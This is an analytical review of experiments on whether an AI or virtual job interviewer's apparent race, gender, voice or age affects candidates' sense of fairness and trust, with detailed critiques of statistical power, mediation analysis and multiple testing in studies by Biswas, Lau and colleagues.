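Surveys offer the longest record of what happens when the apparent race of an on-screen interviewer changes. Conrad, Schober and colleagues (2020), in *Virtual Interviewers, Social Identities, and Survey Measurement Error*, list eleven studies of human interviewers, in which the interviewer's race or ethnicity affected answers to 85 of 145 questions about race (59%). These studies show that people adjust their answers to who is asking, but job interviews rarely ask about racial attitudes, so the figures can't be applied to questions about teamwork or composure.

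In 2003, Krysan and Couper compared live interviewers with a "virtual interviewer", which consisted of video clips of a real person played on a computer. White respondents gave less prejudiced answers to the video than to the live interviewer, as Couper (2013) recounts in *Reducing the Threat of Sensitive Questions in Online Surveys?*. The researchers had expected white respondents to admit more prejudice to the computer.

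In the debriefing, 13% of the white respondents mentioned, without being prompted, wanting to clarify or explain their answers, and none of the Black respondents did. Perhaps people who couldn't explain themselves chose the answer least likely to look racist. Couper tested this idea in two Dutch online surveys about immigrants, with roughly 4,400 and 5,300 respondents, by giving some people a box for comments. If the idea was right, people with the box should have expressed more prejudice, but they expressed slightly less (3.20 against 3.31 on a five-point scale in the first survey, and 3.25 against 3.31 in the second). The Dutch surveys had no interviewer on screen, so they don't settle what happened in 2003, but their results didn't support the best available explanation.

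Krysan and Couper's result is hard to reconcile with the view that people relax when no live interviewer is present. It is limited evidence about matching interviewers and respondents by demographics, because the surprising finding was the difference between live and recorded interviewers.

Conrad and colleagues used virtual interviewers that were closer to today's avatars. They recorded the voices and facial movements of professional interviewers and mapped them onto animated faces, using the same movements for Black and white, male and female versions. They assigned each of 1,735 Americans, half Black and half white, to one of 16 virtual interviewers. About a quarter matched their interviewer on both race and gender, a quarter on neither, and the rest on one of the two.

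The virtual interviewer's race affected answers, but its gender did not. More respondents said they strongly opposed preferences for Black people in hiring and promotion when the interviewer was white. So an animated face can change what people say, at least when its race is relevant to the question.

Afterwards, respondents chose an interviewer for a hypothetical future survey. With equal numbers of each type on offer, random choices would have split evenly:

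| Respondents | Chose a Black interviewer | Chose a female interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 79% | – |
| White | 48% | – |
| Women | – | 60% |
| Men | – | 59% |

Men and women leaned towards a female interviewer to the same degree, so there is no sign that people wanted their own gender. The choices of Black and white respondents, however, were 31 percentage points apart. Nearly all of the preference for one's own race came from Black respondents, while white respondents split almost evenly. In both groups, people who chose an interviewer of their own race tended to report more polarised racial attitudes. But the survey was imaginary, so the choice of face had no consequences, and preferring one interviewer doesn't mean that another would have seemed unfair.

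Respondents in the study also rated their interviewer from −5 (totally reassuring) to +5 (totally eerie). Averaged across the eight faces of each race, the Black interviewers scored about −0.5 and the white ones about 0.4, a gap of roughly a quarter of an SD. Respondents also found the white faces a little less human. Both sets came from the same two face models, so changing a character's apparent race evidently changed other aspects of its appearance. In an experiment with one Black avatar and one white one, researchers could mistake the effect of a badly rendered face for an effect of race.

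### Voice, accent and age

The closest evidence on voice comes from an experiment by Heo and colleagues on job interviews with chatbots. According to Lau and colleagues, it found that gendered chatbot voices affected applicants' language use, their confidence and interviewer ratings. The effect on language deserves the most attention because applicants who phrase their answers differently in response to the voice could get different scores, even from software that scores only the transcript.

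The effect of an AI interviewer's accent remains largely untested. Current speech software can produce accented English, and many systems let an employer pick a new voice for every call. As of September 2025, Tirumala and colleagues knew of no experiment that tailored an AI interviewer's voice to the respondent's demographics. They expect that doing so may have effects similar to changing a human interviewer, which is a reasonable guess based on survey research.

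Candidates may also respond more to an interviewer's personality than to how closely its voice resembles their own. *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions* (2026), an experiment in which 388 people met virtual agents with different voices, cites earlier work by Nass, which found that people were drawn to agents with personalities like their own and that similar vocal cues did not explain the attraction. If that holds for interviews, a brisk candidate might get on better with a brisk male voice than with a hesitant female one, whatever the candidate's gender.

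People may care more about whether a voice's age suits the role than whether it matches their own. Lau and colleagues describe a study by Edwards and colleagues in which students who identified strongly with their age group found an older-sounding AI instructor more credible and more motivating. The students presumably weren't old themselves, but people expect professors to be. Candidates may likewise expect an interviewer to sound senior. In *No Not That Voice Again* (2025), older adults invited to customise a voice assistant attached stereotypes to its age, gender and race. These studies don't show how a 60-year-old applicant reacts to a young-sounding interviewer when a job is at stake.

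### Hiding both parties behind robots

If visible identity causes the problem, an employer could try to hide it. Nørskov, Damholdt and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Applicant Fairness Perceptions of a Robot-Mediated Job Interview*, using a Telenoid, a pale, doll-like robot designed to have no apparent gender or age. The candidate and the interviewer sat in separate rooms, each facing a robot that relayed the other person's speech and head and lip movements. A human still asked the questions and made the judgments, so this was not an AI interview.

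The researchers predicted that people would find an interview with robots fairer than one face to face, since neither party could react to the other's looks. They showed 235 business students in Denmark two videos of about 40 seconds, one of each kind. In both, a recruiter called Mark interviewed a designer called Anna, with identical dialogue.

The students judged the face-to-face interview fairer. On standardised scales, the robot version scored 0.29 lower for procedural justice and 0.44 lower for interactional fairness, meaning polite and respectful treatment, even though Mark said the same words. The students' willingness to accept the job, apply again or recommend the employer if they were in Anna's place dropped most, by 0.71. Controlling for the fairness ratings reduced that gap to 0.49, so something besides perceived unfairness also put them off. Whether Anna came across as an introvert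 or an extravert made no difference.

The robot's appearance is an obvious possible explanation. Only 11 students left comments, but one called the robot a doll that made the interview "bizarre", and another disliked its "crucified posture". Others missed the chemistry of meeting in person. Nørskov and colleagues suggest that an uncanny-valley effect may have contributed, and that viewers had no time to get used to the machine in 40 seconds.

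The experiment introduced the robot and the anonymity together, so it can't show which of them the students disliked. The anonymity was also incomplete, because the robots relayed the speakers' voices and the introduction had told viewers that Anna was a woman and Mark a man. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that candidates will welcome a procedure simply because it hides their appearance. Nørskov and colleagues point out that people who have faced discrimination might value that protection more. The researchers had chosen business students partly because such students were unlikely to expect discrimination.

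## Does the virtual interviewer's race or gender change how candidates experience the interview?

Biswas and colleagues tested this more directly than the experiment that hid both parties behind robots. They kept the interviewer's face on the screen and changed only its apparent race or gender. Each of the 218 participants did a mock interview for a customer-support job like Rosa's. The study found no sign that the virtual interviewer's race or gender affected how people felt about the interview. But the participants' own race was clearly related to their ratings, with Black participants finding the interview fairer than white participants did.

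The first result makes large effects unlikely, but the experiment was too small to rule out modest ones. Biswas and colleagues also did not test whether people prefer an interviewer who shares their race or gender.

### The interview

The researchers recruited 236 people from the US and UK through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All of them had worked in customer-facing jobs and agreed to be recorded. The researchers excluded twelve people who failed an attention check, and six non-binary participants because there were so few of them. This left 60 white men, 60 white women, 55 Black men and 43 Black women, with an average age of 35.

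Each participant met one of six virtual interviewers, chosen at random, and about 36 people met each one. The interviewer looked Black or white and was female, male or non-binary. All six had realistic avatars, spoke the same lines in the same accent, and nodded, smiled and made eye contact in the same way. A short profile beside the picture gave the interviewer's age, role and gender.

The interview began with standard introductory questions, moved on to hypothetical situations at work, and ended with practical questions about qualifications, availability and salary expectations. Participants could ask for clarification.

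The software waited for a silence long enough to suggest that the participant had finished, allowing more time after a question about a work situation than after a quick factual one. It then transcribed the answer and matched it to one of more than 45 "intents", categories for what a speaker is trying to say or do. Another program tracked the remaining questions and used the intent to choose a response. The video player then showed a clip of the avatar giving that response, with nods and filler phrases to cover any delay. An AI model also generated follow-up questions.

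The software responded in real time, so this was a live AI interview, although Biswas and colleagues call it an AVI. The results may not apply to an ordinary AVI, where the virtual interviewer doesn't react to the answers, so its face might matter less.

Random assignment is the main strength of the design. Apart from chance differences, the people who met a Black interviewer were no different from those who met a white one, so a clear gap in their ratings could only have come from the interviewer. But each combination of race and gender had only one avatar, so a badly rendered face could have hidden a real preference or created a false one.

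### What participants rated

After the interview, participants filled in a survey with four main scales:

| Scale | Questions | What they covered |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived fairness | 10, rated 1–7 | The process, the hiring decision, and whether the interview was respectful and informative |
| Social presence and perception | 8, rated 1–7 | How warm and competent the interviewer seemed, and the sense of dealing with a social being |
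| Privacy and emotional response | 10, rated 1–7 | Worries about misuse of data, and feelings of creepiness |
| Impression management | 4, rated 1–5 | How well participants thought they had presented their skills and knowledge, including through body language |

Each scale combines several things that could vary independently. A candidate might find the process fair but the interviewer curt, and these reactions would partly cancel out in the fairness score. Candidates also had no real hiring decision to judge. The impression-management scale measures how well they thought they came across, not how hard they tried.

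None of the scales directly measured whether participants thought the interviewer was biased against people like them. The researchers also didn't compare how well participants performed, so the experiment can't show whether the avatar would have changed anyone's interview score.

Biswas and colleagues also measured participants' interest in technology and their anxiety about interviews, to adjust for both. They say in one place that they measured anxiety before the interview and in another that they did so afterwards. If they measured it afterwards, adjusting for it could remove part of the effect they were looking for, because an interviewer can make people anxious.

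### The result for the avatars

The differences between the six avatars were no larger than chance would produce. For fairness, the p-value was .92, meaning that if the avatars made no difference, random assignment would still produce gaps at least this large 92% of the time. The p-values for the other three scales were .83 for social presence and perception, .84 for privacy and emotional response, and .88 for impression management, and a fifth measure, perceived outcome, had a p-value of .86.

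These results were far from statistically significant. The researchers used a Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all participants from lowest to highest and checks whether some groups tend to rank above others. With six groups and no real differences, the test statistic averages about 5. The five statistics here ranged from 1.4 to 2.1, so the avatars' ratings were closer together than they would usually be by chance.

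A p-value of .92 doesn't mean there is a 92% chance that the avatar makes no difference. Lakens (2016) warns in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* that researchers often interpret a non-significant result as "no effect" when their study might well have missed a real one. How serious this problem is here depends on the size of the effect.

### How large an effect would the experiment have detected?

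A study's statistical power is its chance of finding a significant result if there is a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which means accepting a one-in-five chance of missing the effect.

The simplest comparison for working out this experiment's power is between the 109 or so people who met a Black interviewer and the 109 or so who met a white one. Even if the interviewer's race had no effect, the two groups' average ratings would differ a little by chance. The typical size of that gap, called the standard error, is √(2/109), or about 0.135 SD. By the usual 5% standard, a gap is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.27 SD here.

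A true effect of exactly 0.27 SD would reach that threshold only half the time, because luck would push the observed gap below it as often as above it. For 80% power, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.135 ≈ 0.38 SD

Fairness ratings had an SD of about one point, so this is roughly 0.4 points on the seven-point scale. Lakens, in *Sample Size Justification*, recommends checking power across a range of possible effects. For the comparison between Black and white interviewers, the same method gives these figures:

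| True gap between Black and white interviewers | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|
| 0.1 SD | 11% |
| 0.2 SD | 31% |
| 0.3 SD | 60% |
| 0.38 SD | 80% |
| 0.5 SD | 96% |

The experiment would therefore have missed a gap of 0.2 SD about two times out of three. It had even less power to detect gender gaps, because each of the three genders had only about 73 participants. A comparison between two of them has 80% power only for gaps of about 0.46 SD or more.

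These figures somewhat overstate the study's sensitivity, because Biswas and colleagues tested for any pattern of differences among all six avatars at once. Such a test is less sensitive to a simple gap between Black and white interviewers, and would have detected a gap of 0.38 SD only a little more than half the time. They had planned their sample to detect a medium-sized effect, which is a gap of 0.5 SD if only the interviewer's race matters.

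The results still limit how large the effect of race could be. The test statistic for fairness was 1.39, and it reflects every kind of difference among the six avatars. Even if all of it came from race, the observed gap between Black and white interviewers would be only √1.39, or 1.18, standard errors, which is about 0.16 SD. The margin of error is 0.27 SD either way, so the true gap could be about 0.43 SD at most, and it is probably much smaller. I take this as decent evidence against a large overall effect on perceived fairness and weak evidence against a small one.

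Lakens explains in *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* that no experiment can prove that an effect is exactly zero. In an equivalence test, researchers instead choose the smallest difference that would matter in practice and test whether their data rule out anything larger. To have a good chance of ruling out gaps of more than 0.2 SD, Biswas and colleagues would have needed about 430 people for each avatar race, four times as many as they had. Conrad and colleagues surveyed about twice that many, nearly 870 for each race of virtual interviewer, but none of them were being interviewed for a job.

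A 0.2 SD drop in how fair candidates find the interview wouldn't change their scores, so it would matter mainly if it led some of them to withdraw or turn down an offer. A drop of the same size in a candidate's interview score would noticeably lower their chance of being shortlisted.

### What the comparison would hide

Participants could have preferred avatars of their own race without the reported results showing it. Biswas and colleagues compared the six avatars with one another, averaging over all participants, and compared the four groups of participants, averaging over all avatars. They didn't report whether the differences between avatars depended on who was rating them, and a test of matching requires that interaction.

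These invented fairness ratings show how a strong preference could disappear:

| | Black interviewer | White interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Black participants | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| White participants | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| Average, with equal numbers of each | 5.7 | 5.7 |

Everyone in this example prefers an interviewer of their own race by 0.4 points, yet the two interviewers get the same average. The averages for Black participants (6.0) and white participants (5.4) also match those in the real experiment. The published results are therefore equally compatible with a fairly strong preference for an interviewer of the same race and with no such preference.

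Biswas and colleagues had a large enough sample for a rough test of matching, but not for a good one if only some participants cared about it. In the survey by Conrad and colleagues, nearly all the preference for an interviewer of one's own race came from Black respondents. Biswas and colleagues had only 98 Black participants, about 49 for each avatar race, so comparing those two groups would have had 80% power only for differences of about 0.57 SD or more. Lau and colleagues did test matching, in an interview that ended with a rejection.

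Biswas and colleagues contrast their result with face-to-face interviews, where they say demographic differences have significant effects, but their experiment had no human interviewers and so can't support that contrast. The research on human interviewers is also less clear than they suggest, since the largest studies of structured interviews found that similarity between interviewer and candidate had almost no effect on ratings. Kleinlogel and colleagues did include face-to-face interviews, but only to compare formats. To find out whether race matters less with a virtual interviewer than with a human one, researchers would have to vary the interviewer's race in both.

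Participants also weren't applying for a real job. They earned $15 an hour, and a bad interview had no consequences for them. As Biswas and colleagues acknowledge, real applicants have a different motive. Someone who needs the job may look harder for signs of how the employer sees people like them, or may be too focused on the questions to notice the interviewer's face. The experiment also can't show whether an avatar discourages people from applying, because everyone in it had already agreed to a recorded interview.

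Three of the six authors worked at SHL Labs, the research arm of a company that sells hiring assessments, and SHL Labs helped fund the study. An independent replication would therefore be useful, though I see nothing in the avatar result that depends on a favourable choice of analysis.

### Black participants gave higher ratings

The participants' own demographics made much more difference than the interviewer's. These are the average ratings:

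| Participants | Fairness (1–7) | Social presence and perception (1–7) | Impression management (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 5.94 | 5.39 | 4.09 |
| White women | 5.28 | 4.67 | 3.69 |
| Black men | 6.09 | 5.70 | 4.14 |
| White men | 5.50 | 4.79 | 3.68 |

Black men rated the interview 0.59 points fairer than white men did. This is a medium-sized difference of 0.58 SD, based on a combined SD of about 1.01 (1.05 for Black men and 0.98 for white men). The gap between Black and white women was 0.72 SD.

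Every significant difference on these scales was between a group of Black participants and a group of white ones. Men gave slightly higher fairness ratings than women of the same race. The four groups barely differed on privacy and emotional response (p = .85).

White participants thought the interview was fair, with average ratings well above 4, the middle of the scale, and Black participants thought it was very fair. Black participants may have been comparing the software with human interviewers they had reason to distrust, but the survey didn't ask about that.

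White participants reported less use of impression management on average, and the corresponding estimates in the later analysis were also lower. Biswas and colleagues mistakenly write the opposite in one sentence summarising their findings.

### How mediation analysis works

Biswas and colleagues suspected that Black participants found the interview fairer because the virtual interviewer seemed warmer, more competent and more like a real social partner to them. They examined this with mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two variables runs through a third, called the mediator.

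Simonsohn (2022), in *Mediation Analysis is Counterintuitively Invalid*, uses the example of a calculus course in which some students get weekly quizzes. Suppose the quizzes raise final grades by 5 points. They might do so by making students study more, or in some other way, such as giving them practice under exam conditions.

The researcher estimates two links. Say students with quizzes study 2 hours more per week, and each extra hour goes with a grade that is 1.5 points higher among students who are alike in whether they had quizzes. Multiplying the two gives 3 points, which is the indirect effect, the part that runs through studying. The remaining 2 points are the direct effect, which covers every other route. As Kenny (2025) sets out in a guide to the method, the two parts add up to the total:

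total effect = direct effect + indirect effect

In the interview experiment, the participant's demographic group corresponds to the quizzes, social presence and perception to studying, and perceived fairness to the grade. Biswas and colleagues ran the analysis four times, each time comparing one group with all the other participants.

The pattern was clearest among Black men, who scored 0.76 points higher than the others on social presence and perception. Across participants, each extra point on that scale was associated with about 0.63 more points of perceived fairness. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of 0.48. The total gap in fairness was 0.49, so the direct effect was close to zero.

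White women showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.55 points lower on social presence and perception. They also rated fairness 0.46 points lower, and the indirect effect accounts for 0.34 of those points. For white men, the indirect effect was −0.30, although their total gap in fairness was not significant (p = .07).

These results support one another less than they seem to, because each analysis compared a different group with everyone else in the same sample of 218 people. If Black men score above the overall average, at least one other group has to score below it.

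The pattern for impression management was similar. The indirect effect was 0.32 points for Black men, −0.23 for white women and −0.19 for white men. People who found the interviewer warmer and more socially present also tended to think they had presented themselves better.

### Black women and privacy

None of the indirect effects was significant for Black women, but this doesn't show that social presence works differently for them. They were the smallest group, and the analysis compared them with a pool that included Black men, who gave the highest ratings. The estimated indirect effect on fairness for Black women fell just short of significance (p = .07), and Biswas and colleagues didn't test whether it differed from the effect for Black men.

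The figures for this group also contain errors. Biswas and colleagues estimate that Black women scored 0.376 points higher on social presence and perception, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.08. A confidence interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, so it has to include the estimate. The upper limit was probably meant to be 0.80, which would put the estimate in the middle and match the reported p-value of .088. The interval for their total gap in fairness, from −0.01 to 0.68, includes zero even though the p-value of .041 implies that it shouldn't, which a stray minus sign would explain.

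The direct and indirect effects on privacy concern point in opposite directions. If higher scores mean more concern, as the description of the questions suggests, Black men were 0.58 points more concerned than other people who found the interviewer equally socially present. But Black men also found the interviewer more present, and people who did so tended to be less concerned, which gives an indirect effect of −0.31. This offset about half of the direct effect, and the total difference was not significant. For white women, the direct effect was negative and the indirect effect was positive.

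Kenny calls this inconsistent mediation. It can mean that two real processes mask each other, or that the analysis left something out.

In their summary, Biswas and colleagues say that a stronger sense of the interviewer's presence raised Black men's privacy concerns, and that a weaker one improved white participants' perceptions of privacy. But the indirect effects through social presence have the opposite signs. The summary does match the direct effects for Black men and white women, but those by definition exclude the influence of social presence. An employer who relied on the summary might make an interviewer less lifelike to ease candidates' privacy concerns, but the estimates, taken at face value, suggest that this would increase them.

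### Why the analysis can't establish cause

Social presence explains the gap in fairness, as the word "mediates" suggests, only if making the interviewer seem more present would make people find the interview fairer. The experiment gives little reason to believe this, because the researchers randomised only the avatar, not how present the interviewer seemed. They also couldn't randomise participants' race or gender, and participants rated presence and fairness in the same survey after the interview.

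Candidates' sense of fairness could instead shape how they see the interviewer. If Rosa thinks the questions gave her a fair chance to show what she could do, she may leave in a good mood and then rate the interviewer as warm and competent. In the same analysis, her sense of fairness would appear to come from the interviewer's warmth. Kenny recommends measuring the mediator before the outcome, but an earlier feeling could still have shaped both.

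Something else might also raise both ratings. A participant who enjoys talking about past jobs might like both the interviewer and the process, without either opinion causing the other. Some people also tend to choose high numbers on any scale. That habit can't fully explain the results, because it should also have raised Black participants' scores for privacy concerns, and the groups barely differed on those.

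Biswas and colleagues adjusted for two possible causes of this kind, interest in technology and interview anxiety, and the result changed little. Black men rated fairness about 0.55 points higher than everyone else in the raw data and 0.49 points higher in the mediation analysis. But the researchers would have to adjust for every such cause, and they didn't measure, for example, participants' past experiences with employers.

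Part of the correlation between the two scales may come from similar questions. One scale measures whether candidates found the interviewer friendly, and part of the fairness scale measures whether they found the interview respectful. People who agree with one will usually agree with the other because the two are so close in meaning.

Even if participants could be randomly assigned to groups, the problem would remain. In Simonsohn's example, students are randomly assigned to get quizzes, but those who love maths study more and also do other things that improve their grades. Mediation analysis attributes all of this improvement to studying, so it exaggerates how much of the quizzes' effect is due to studying. In his simulated data, the analysis attributed the entire effect to a mediator that carried none of it.

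These problems are common. Kenny cites a review of 50 mediation studies published in 2002, only seven of which mentioned that an outside factor might affect both the mediator and the outcome. He helped popularize the method by co-authoring a 1986 article whose framework Biswas and colleagues followed. He recalls that the submitted version discussed this problem, but he and his co-author agreed to cut the section at the editor's suggestion.

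Kenny also advises against the bias-corrected bootstrap, which Biswas and colleagues used to test whether the indirect effects were significant. This method re-estimates the effect in thousands of random resamples of the data, then applies a correction that raises the false positive rate to about 7% when the target is 5%. This matters little for the strongest results, which had p-values below .001, but it matters more for the indirect effects among white men, which had p-values of .02.

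A better test would change social presence directly. Zawacki (2022), in *Achieving interview equilibrium*, came closer by randomly assigning participants in a laboratory AVI to watch a video of an employer's representative asking the questions or to read the questions as text. The video increased social presence, and participants who felt more of it rated the interview as fairer. Social presence did not differ significantly between participants told that a human would rate them and those told that an AI would. Neither change affected interview scores.

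This shows that design can increase social presence, which Biswas and colleagues could not show. But the link between presence and perceived fairness is still a correlation, and a video may make an interview seem fairer in other ways, such as by suggesting that the employer has made an effort. Biswas and colleagues go further and advise employers to tailor an interviewer's personality and conversational style to the candidate's demographics. This advice assumes that greater presence makes interviews seem fairer, and that the effect differs between groups. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning Black and white candidates to a warm, responsive interviewer or a flat one with the same face and questions, and seeing whether the gap in perceived fairness changes.

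## Does it help if the AI interviewer shares the candidate's race and gender?

The most direct test so far had mixed results. Lau and colleagues gave 215 people a mock interview with a virtual interviewer that shared their race and gender, only one of the two, or neither, and then rejected everyone. People trusted the interviewer about equally whether or not it resembled them. After the rejection, those who had an interviewer of another race were a little more likely to suspect that their ethnicity had affected their treatment. But a full match didn't make the rejection seem any fairer than no match, and people with a partial match found it the least fair.

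These differences are small, and the statistical evidence for them is weak. The experiment also used a live AI interview, not an AVI. The interviewer greeted people by name, reacted to their answers and delivered the rejection itself. In an AVI, the virtual interviewer doesn't react to answers, and the decision may arrive by email days later. Candidates then have less reason to connect the decision with the interviewer's face, so any effect of a match could be weaker or absent.

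### A three-minute interview and a scripted rejection

The participants, recruited through Prolific in July 2025, lived in the UK, Germany and the US. There were 113 white and 102 Black participants, and about half of each group were women. They imagined applying for a customer-support job at a tech company and answered four questions about their background, a time they had helped someone, how they respond to criticism, and how they would handle a frustrated customer. The interview took about three minutes. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, generated the interviewer's lines, and HeyGen's software turned them into a photorealistic talking face. The interviewer could ask for clarification, or ask a follow-up question when an answer was very short.

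The four avatars were a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman, all with the same background and voice settings. About 95% of participants identified the avatar's race and gender as the researchers intended. Each of the four conditions (full match, racial match only, gender match only and no match) had between 51 and 57 people.

Every avatar appeared in every condition, which makes it harder to mistake the effect of a badly rendered face for an effect of matching. The Black female avatar matched Black women on both race and gender, Black men on race only, white women on gender only, and white men on neither. If everyone disliked that face, ratings in all four conditions would fall by about the same amount. A face could distort the comparison only if some groups of participants reacted to it differently from others.

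After the interview, participants saw a loading screen and clicked a button to check the decision. In a recorded video, the same avatar thanked them and said "we won't be moving forward with your application", without giving a reason. Participants learned at the end that nobody had evaluated their answers, so those who had thought the decision didn't reflect their performance were right.

Lau and colleagues asked some questions before the rejection and others after it:

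| Measure | When | Did matching make a difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the interviewer | Before the rejection | No significant difference |
| Willingness to have another AI interview, and comfort with being assessed by one | Before | No results by match |
| Procedural justice | After | No results |
| Distributive justice | After | Lowest with a partial match |
| Belief that ethnicity influenced the treatment | After | Higher with a racial mismatch |
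| Belief that gender influenced the treatment | After | No results |

### Before the decision

The earliest sign that matching mattered was in participants' eye movements. Webcam software estimated where they were looking and calculated a score that is higher when long looks at the avatar's face are followed by short eye movements, a pattern of concentrated attention. The score averaged 0.43 when the avatar's race differed from the participant's and 0.35 when it was the same (p = .029), a gap of about 0.27 SD. Matching gender made no clear difference.

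Only 152 people had usable eye-tracking recordings, and the accuracy of this method can vary between ethnic groups. Concentrated attention also doesn't reveal what people were thinking. Lau and colleagues suggest that participants were more vigilant, but an unfamiliar type of face may just take more effort to process. The researchers don't claim that looking harder at the face caused anyone to suspect bias later.

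After the interview, participants rated the interviewer on 27 pairs of opposite words. Eighteen pairs, such as incompetent–competent, measured cognitive trust, which is confidence in someone's ability and reliability. The other nine, such as ignoring–caring, measured affective trust, the feeling that someone means well. Average trust was high in all four conditions, from 5.44 to 5.53 on a seven-point scale, and no effect of matching came close to significance. Social identity theory predicts more trust in an interviewer from the participant's own group. A modest advantage for matched interviewers is still possible, but a gap of half a point is unlikely.

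The avatar's own race did make a difference. Participants rated the Black avatars 5.64 for cognitive trust and the white avatars 5.28 (p = .020). They were also more willing to have another interview with the AI after meeting a Black avatar, and more comfortable with the idea of being assessed by one. Each difference was about a third of a standard deviation.

Individual faces can skew these comparisons more easily than the matching comparison, because these depend directly on how people felt about two Black faces and two white ones. For cognitive trust, the gap was 0.61 points between the two male avatars and only 0.13 between the two female ones. The difference between those gaps was not significant, but one appealing Black man and one unappealing white man could have produced much of the result. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that some differences may reflect the particular faces.

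### Suspicion of bias after the rejection

After the rejection, participants rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that their ethnicity may have influenced how the AI interviewer treated them. The average was 2.19 for people with an interviewer of another race and 1.82 for people with an interviewer of their own race (p = .027). The gap is 0.37 points (0.31 SD), but by a rough calculation from the published figures, the true gap could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.68 points.

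Both averages are below 3, the middle of the scale, so the typical participant did not think ethnicity had played a part, but a racial mismatch seems to have made people less sure.

The question is also ambiguous, and someone could agree that ethnicity influenced their treatment because they thought it had helped them. Another question asked more clearly about feeling disadvantaged because of one's background, but the paper doesn't report its result separately. It also doesn't report the average of the four bias questions, although it describes combining them into a scale.

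Participants answered these questions only after hearing the decision. Some may have become suspicious during the interview, and the rejection may not have increased their suspicion. To find out, the researchers would have had to ask before the decision as well, or offer some participants the job.

### The partial-match result

Four questions measured distributive justice, for example whether the outcome was justified given the participant's performance. These are the average scores on the five-point scale, where higher means fairer:

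| | Different gender | Same gender |
|---|---|---|
| Different race | 2.90 | 2.64 |
| Same race | 2.62 | 2.92 |

The effect of sharing the interviewer's gender depended on race. When the interviewer was of another race, sharing the participant's gender was associated with a score 0.26 points lower (2.64 − 2.90), but when the interviewer was of the same race, the score was 0.30 points higher (2.92 − 2.62). This interaction was statistically significant (p = .030). It doesn't fit the idea that matches simply reassure people, because then each shared trait would raise the score and a full match would score clearly highest.

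A researcher who tested only racial matching, or only gender matching, would have missed the pattern and concluded that matching made no difference to how fair the outcome seemed. Fairness ratings averaged 2.77 for people with an interviewer of their own race (the midpoint between 2.62 and 2.92) and also 2.77 for people with an interviewer of another race. They averaged 2.78 for people whose interviewer shared their gender and 2.76 for people whose interviewer did not.

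The interaction can also be read as a comparison between the partial matches, which averaged 2.63, and the other two conditions, which averaged 2.91, a gap of 0.28 points (about 0.29 SD). Even the higher scores were slightly below the middle of the scale, as one might expect from people who had just been rejected without a reason.

A partial match seeming worse than no match is hard to explain. Rejection seemed slightly fairer after a full match than after a partial match or no match, which counts against disappointed expectations as the reason, since a full match should raise a candidate's hopes the most. Lau and colleagues suggest instead that mixed cues lead candidates to scrutinize the decision more closely. If so, candidates with partial matches might also have looked at the face most intently. But candidates' attention was more concentrated when the interviewer's race differed from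 theirs, whether or not the gender matched, and there was no sign of an interaction (p = .66). The eye-tracking data therefore don't support the explanation, though they don't refute it either, because attention to a face isn't the same as scrutiny of a decision.

The words participants used don't help much either. Software that scores text from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive) rated answers slightly more positive with a partial match (0.20 and 0.23) than in the other conditions (0.17 and 0.18). Yet people with partial matches later gave the lowest fairness ratings. Lau and colleagues interpret this cautiously, since such programs can give the same text different scores.

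### How strong is the evidence?

An interaction doesn't show that any two specific conditions differ. Lau and colleagues conclude that partial matches seemed less fair than both a full match and no match, but they report no direct tests of those comparisons. Ordinary t-tests on their published means and SDs give p-values of about .08 for partial matches against a full match and .10 against no match. Comparing each type of partial match separately gives p-values from .11 to .18. None is significant at the .05 level. The original analysis used ranks, so its p-values would differ somewhat, but the direct evidence that a partial match is worse than no match is weak.

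The researchers also ran many tests, including 24 reported for matching alone, which cover the effects of race, gender and their combination on eight measures. If matching had no effect, about one of the 24 would still be significant by chance. Four were significant, which is more than expected, but the measures overlap and the researchers may have tested other measures that they don't report.

Lau and colleagues don't describe any correction for this. The simplest one, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual threshold of .05 by the number of tests. Even correcting for only the two main results after the rejection would lower the threshold to .025, and both results would miss it, with p-values of .027 and .030. The correction is strict, so a result that fails it may still be real.

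The paper's seven significant results, including those for the avatars' own race, all have p-values between .019 and .040. In a study with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, about three quarters of the significant results should have p-values below .01, but none of these do. The pattern looks more like a mixture of luck and effects that were too small for the sample to detect reliably, though seven overlapping results aren't enough to be sure.

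Significant effects found in small samples also tend to be overestimates. With about 107 people per group, a difference has to reach roughly 0.27 SD to be significant. If the true effect of a partial match is 0.1 SD, a significant estimate of it would have to be nearly three times too large. The reported effects of about 0.3 SD are therefore more likely to be too large than too small.

Participants answered seven questions about procedural justice, the measure closest to whether the interview itself felt fair, but those results are missing. Without them, nobody can tell whether a match affected people's view of the process or only of the outcome. The result on gender bias is also missing, and it would show whether a gender mismatch raises suspicion as a racial one seems to. If neither measure showed an effect, the study would have found only a few scattered differences overall.

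Lau and colleagues argue that because they assigned people at random, individual differences cannot explain the gaps in fairness. But randomly assigned groups can still differ by chance. In the gender-match group, for example, 81% had at least moderate experience of interviews or oral exams, against 68% in the no-match group. The p-values account for such chance differences, and here they are high enough that chance could plausibly explain the gaps.

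The researchers also didn't ask participants how well they thought they had done. The software had instructions to keep a "supportive and motivational tone", and one participant was surprised by the rejection because the interviewer had called their answers good. Praise followed by an unexplained rejection could make any outcome seem unfair. Differences in how participants judged their own answers would then make the conditions harder to compare.

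Lau and colleagues list further limitations. Speech-recognition failures interrupted the interview for 20 participants. The analysis left out non-binary people and anyone who was neither Black nor white, including people of mixed ethnicity. The participants were not applying for a real job.

### Did trust collapse after the rejection?

Lau and colleagues measured trust only once, before the decision, so their experiment can't show whether rejection reduced it, though it may well have. Press coverage nevertheless reported a drop. In the university's press release, Becker (2026) wrote that applicants mostly trust the avatars "but only until they receive a rejection". Nordqvist (2026), in *Why even unbiased AI can seem unfair in job interviews*, also wrote that trust deteriorates if applicants don't get the job.

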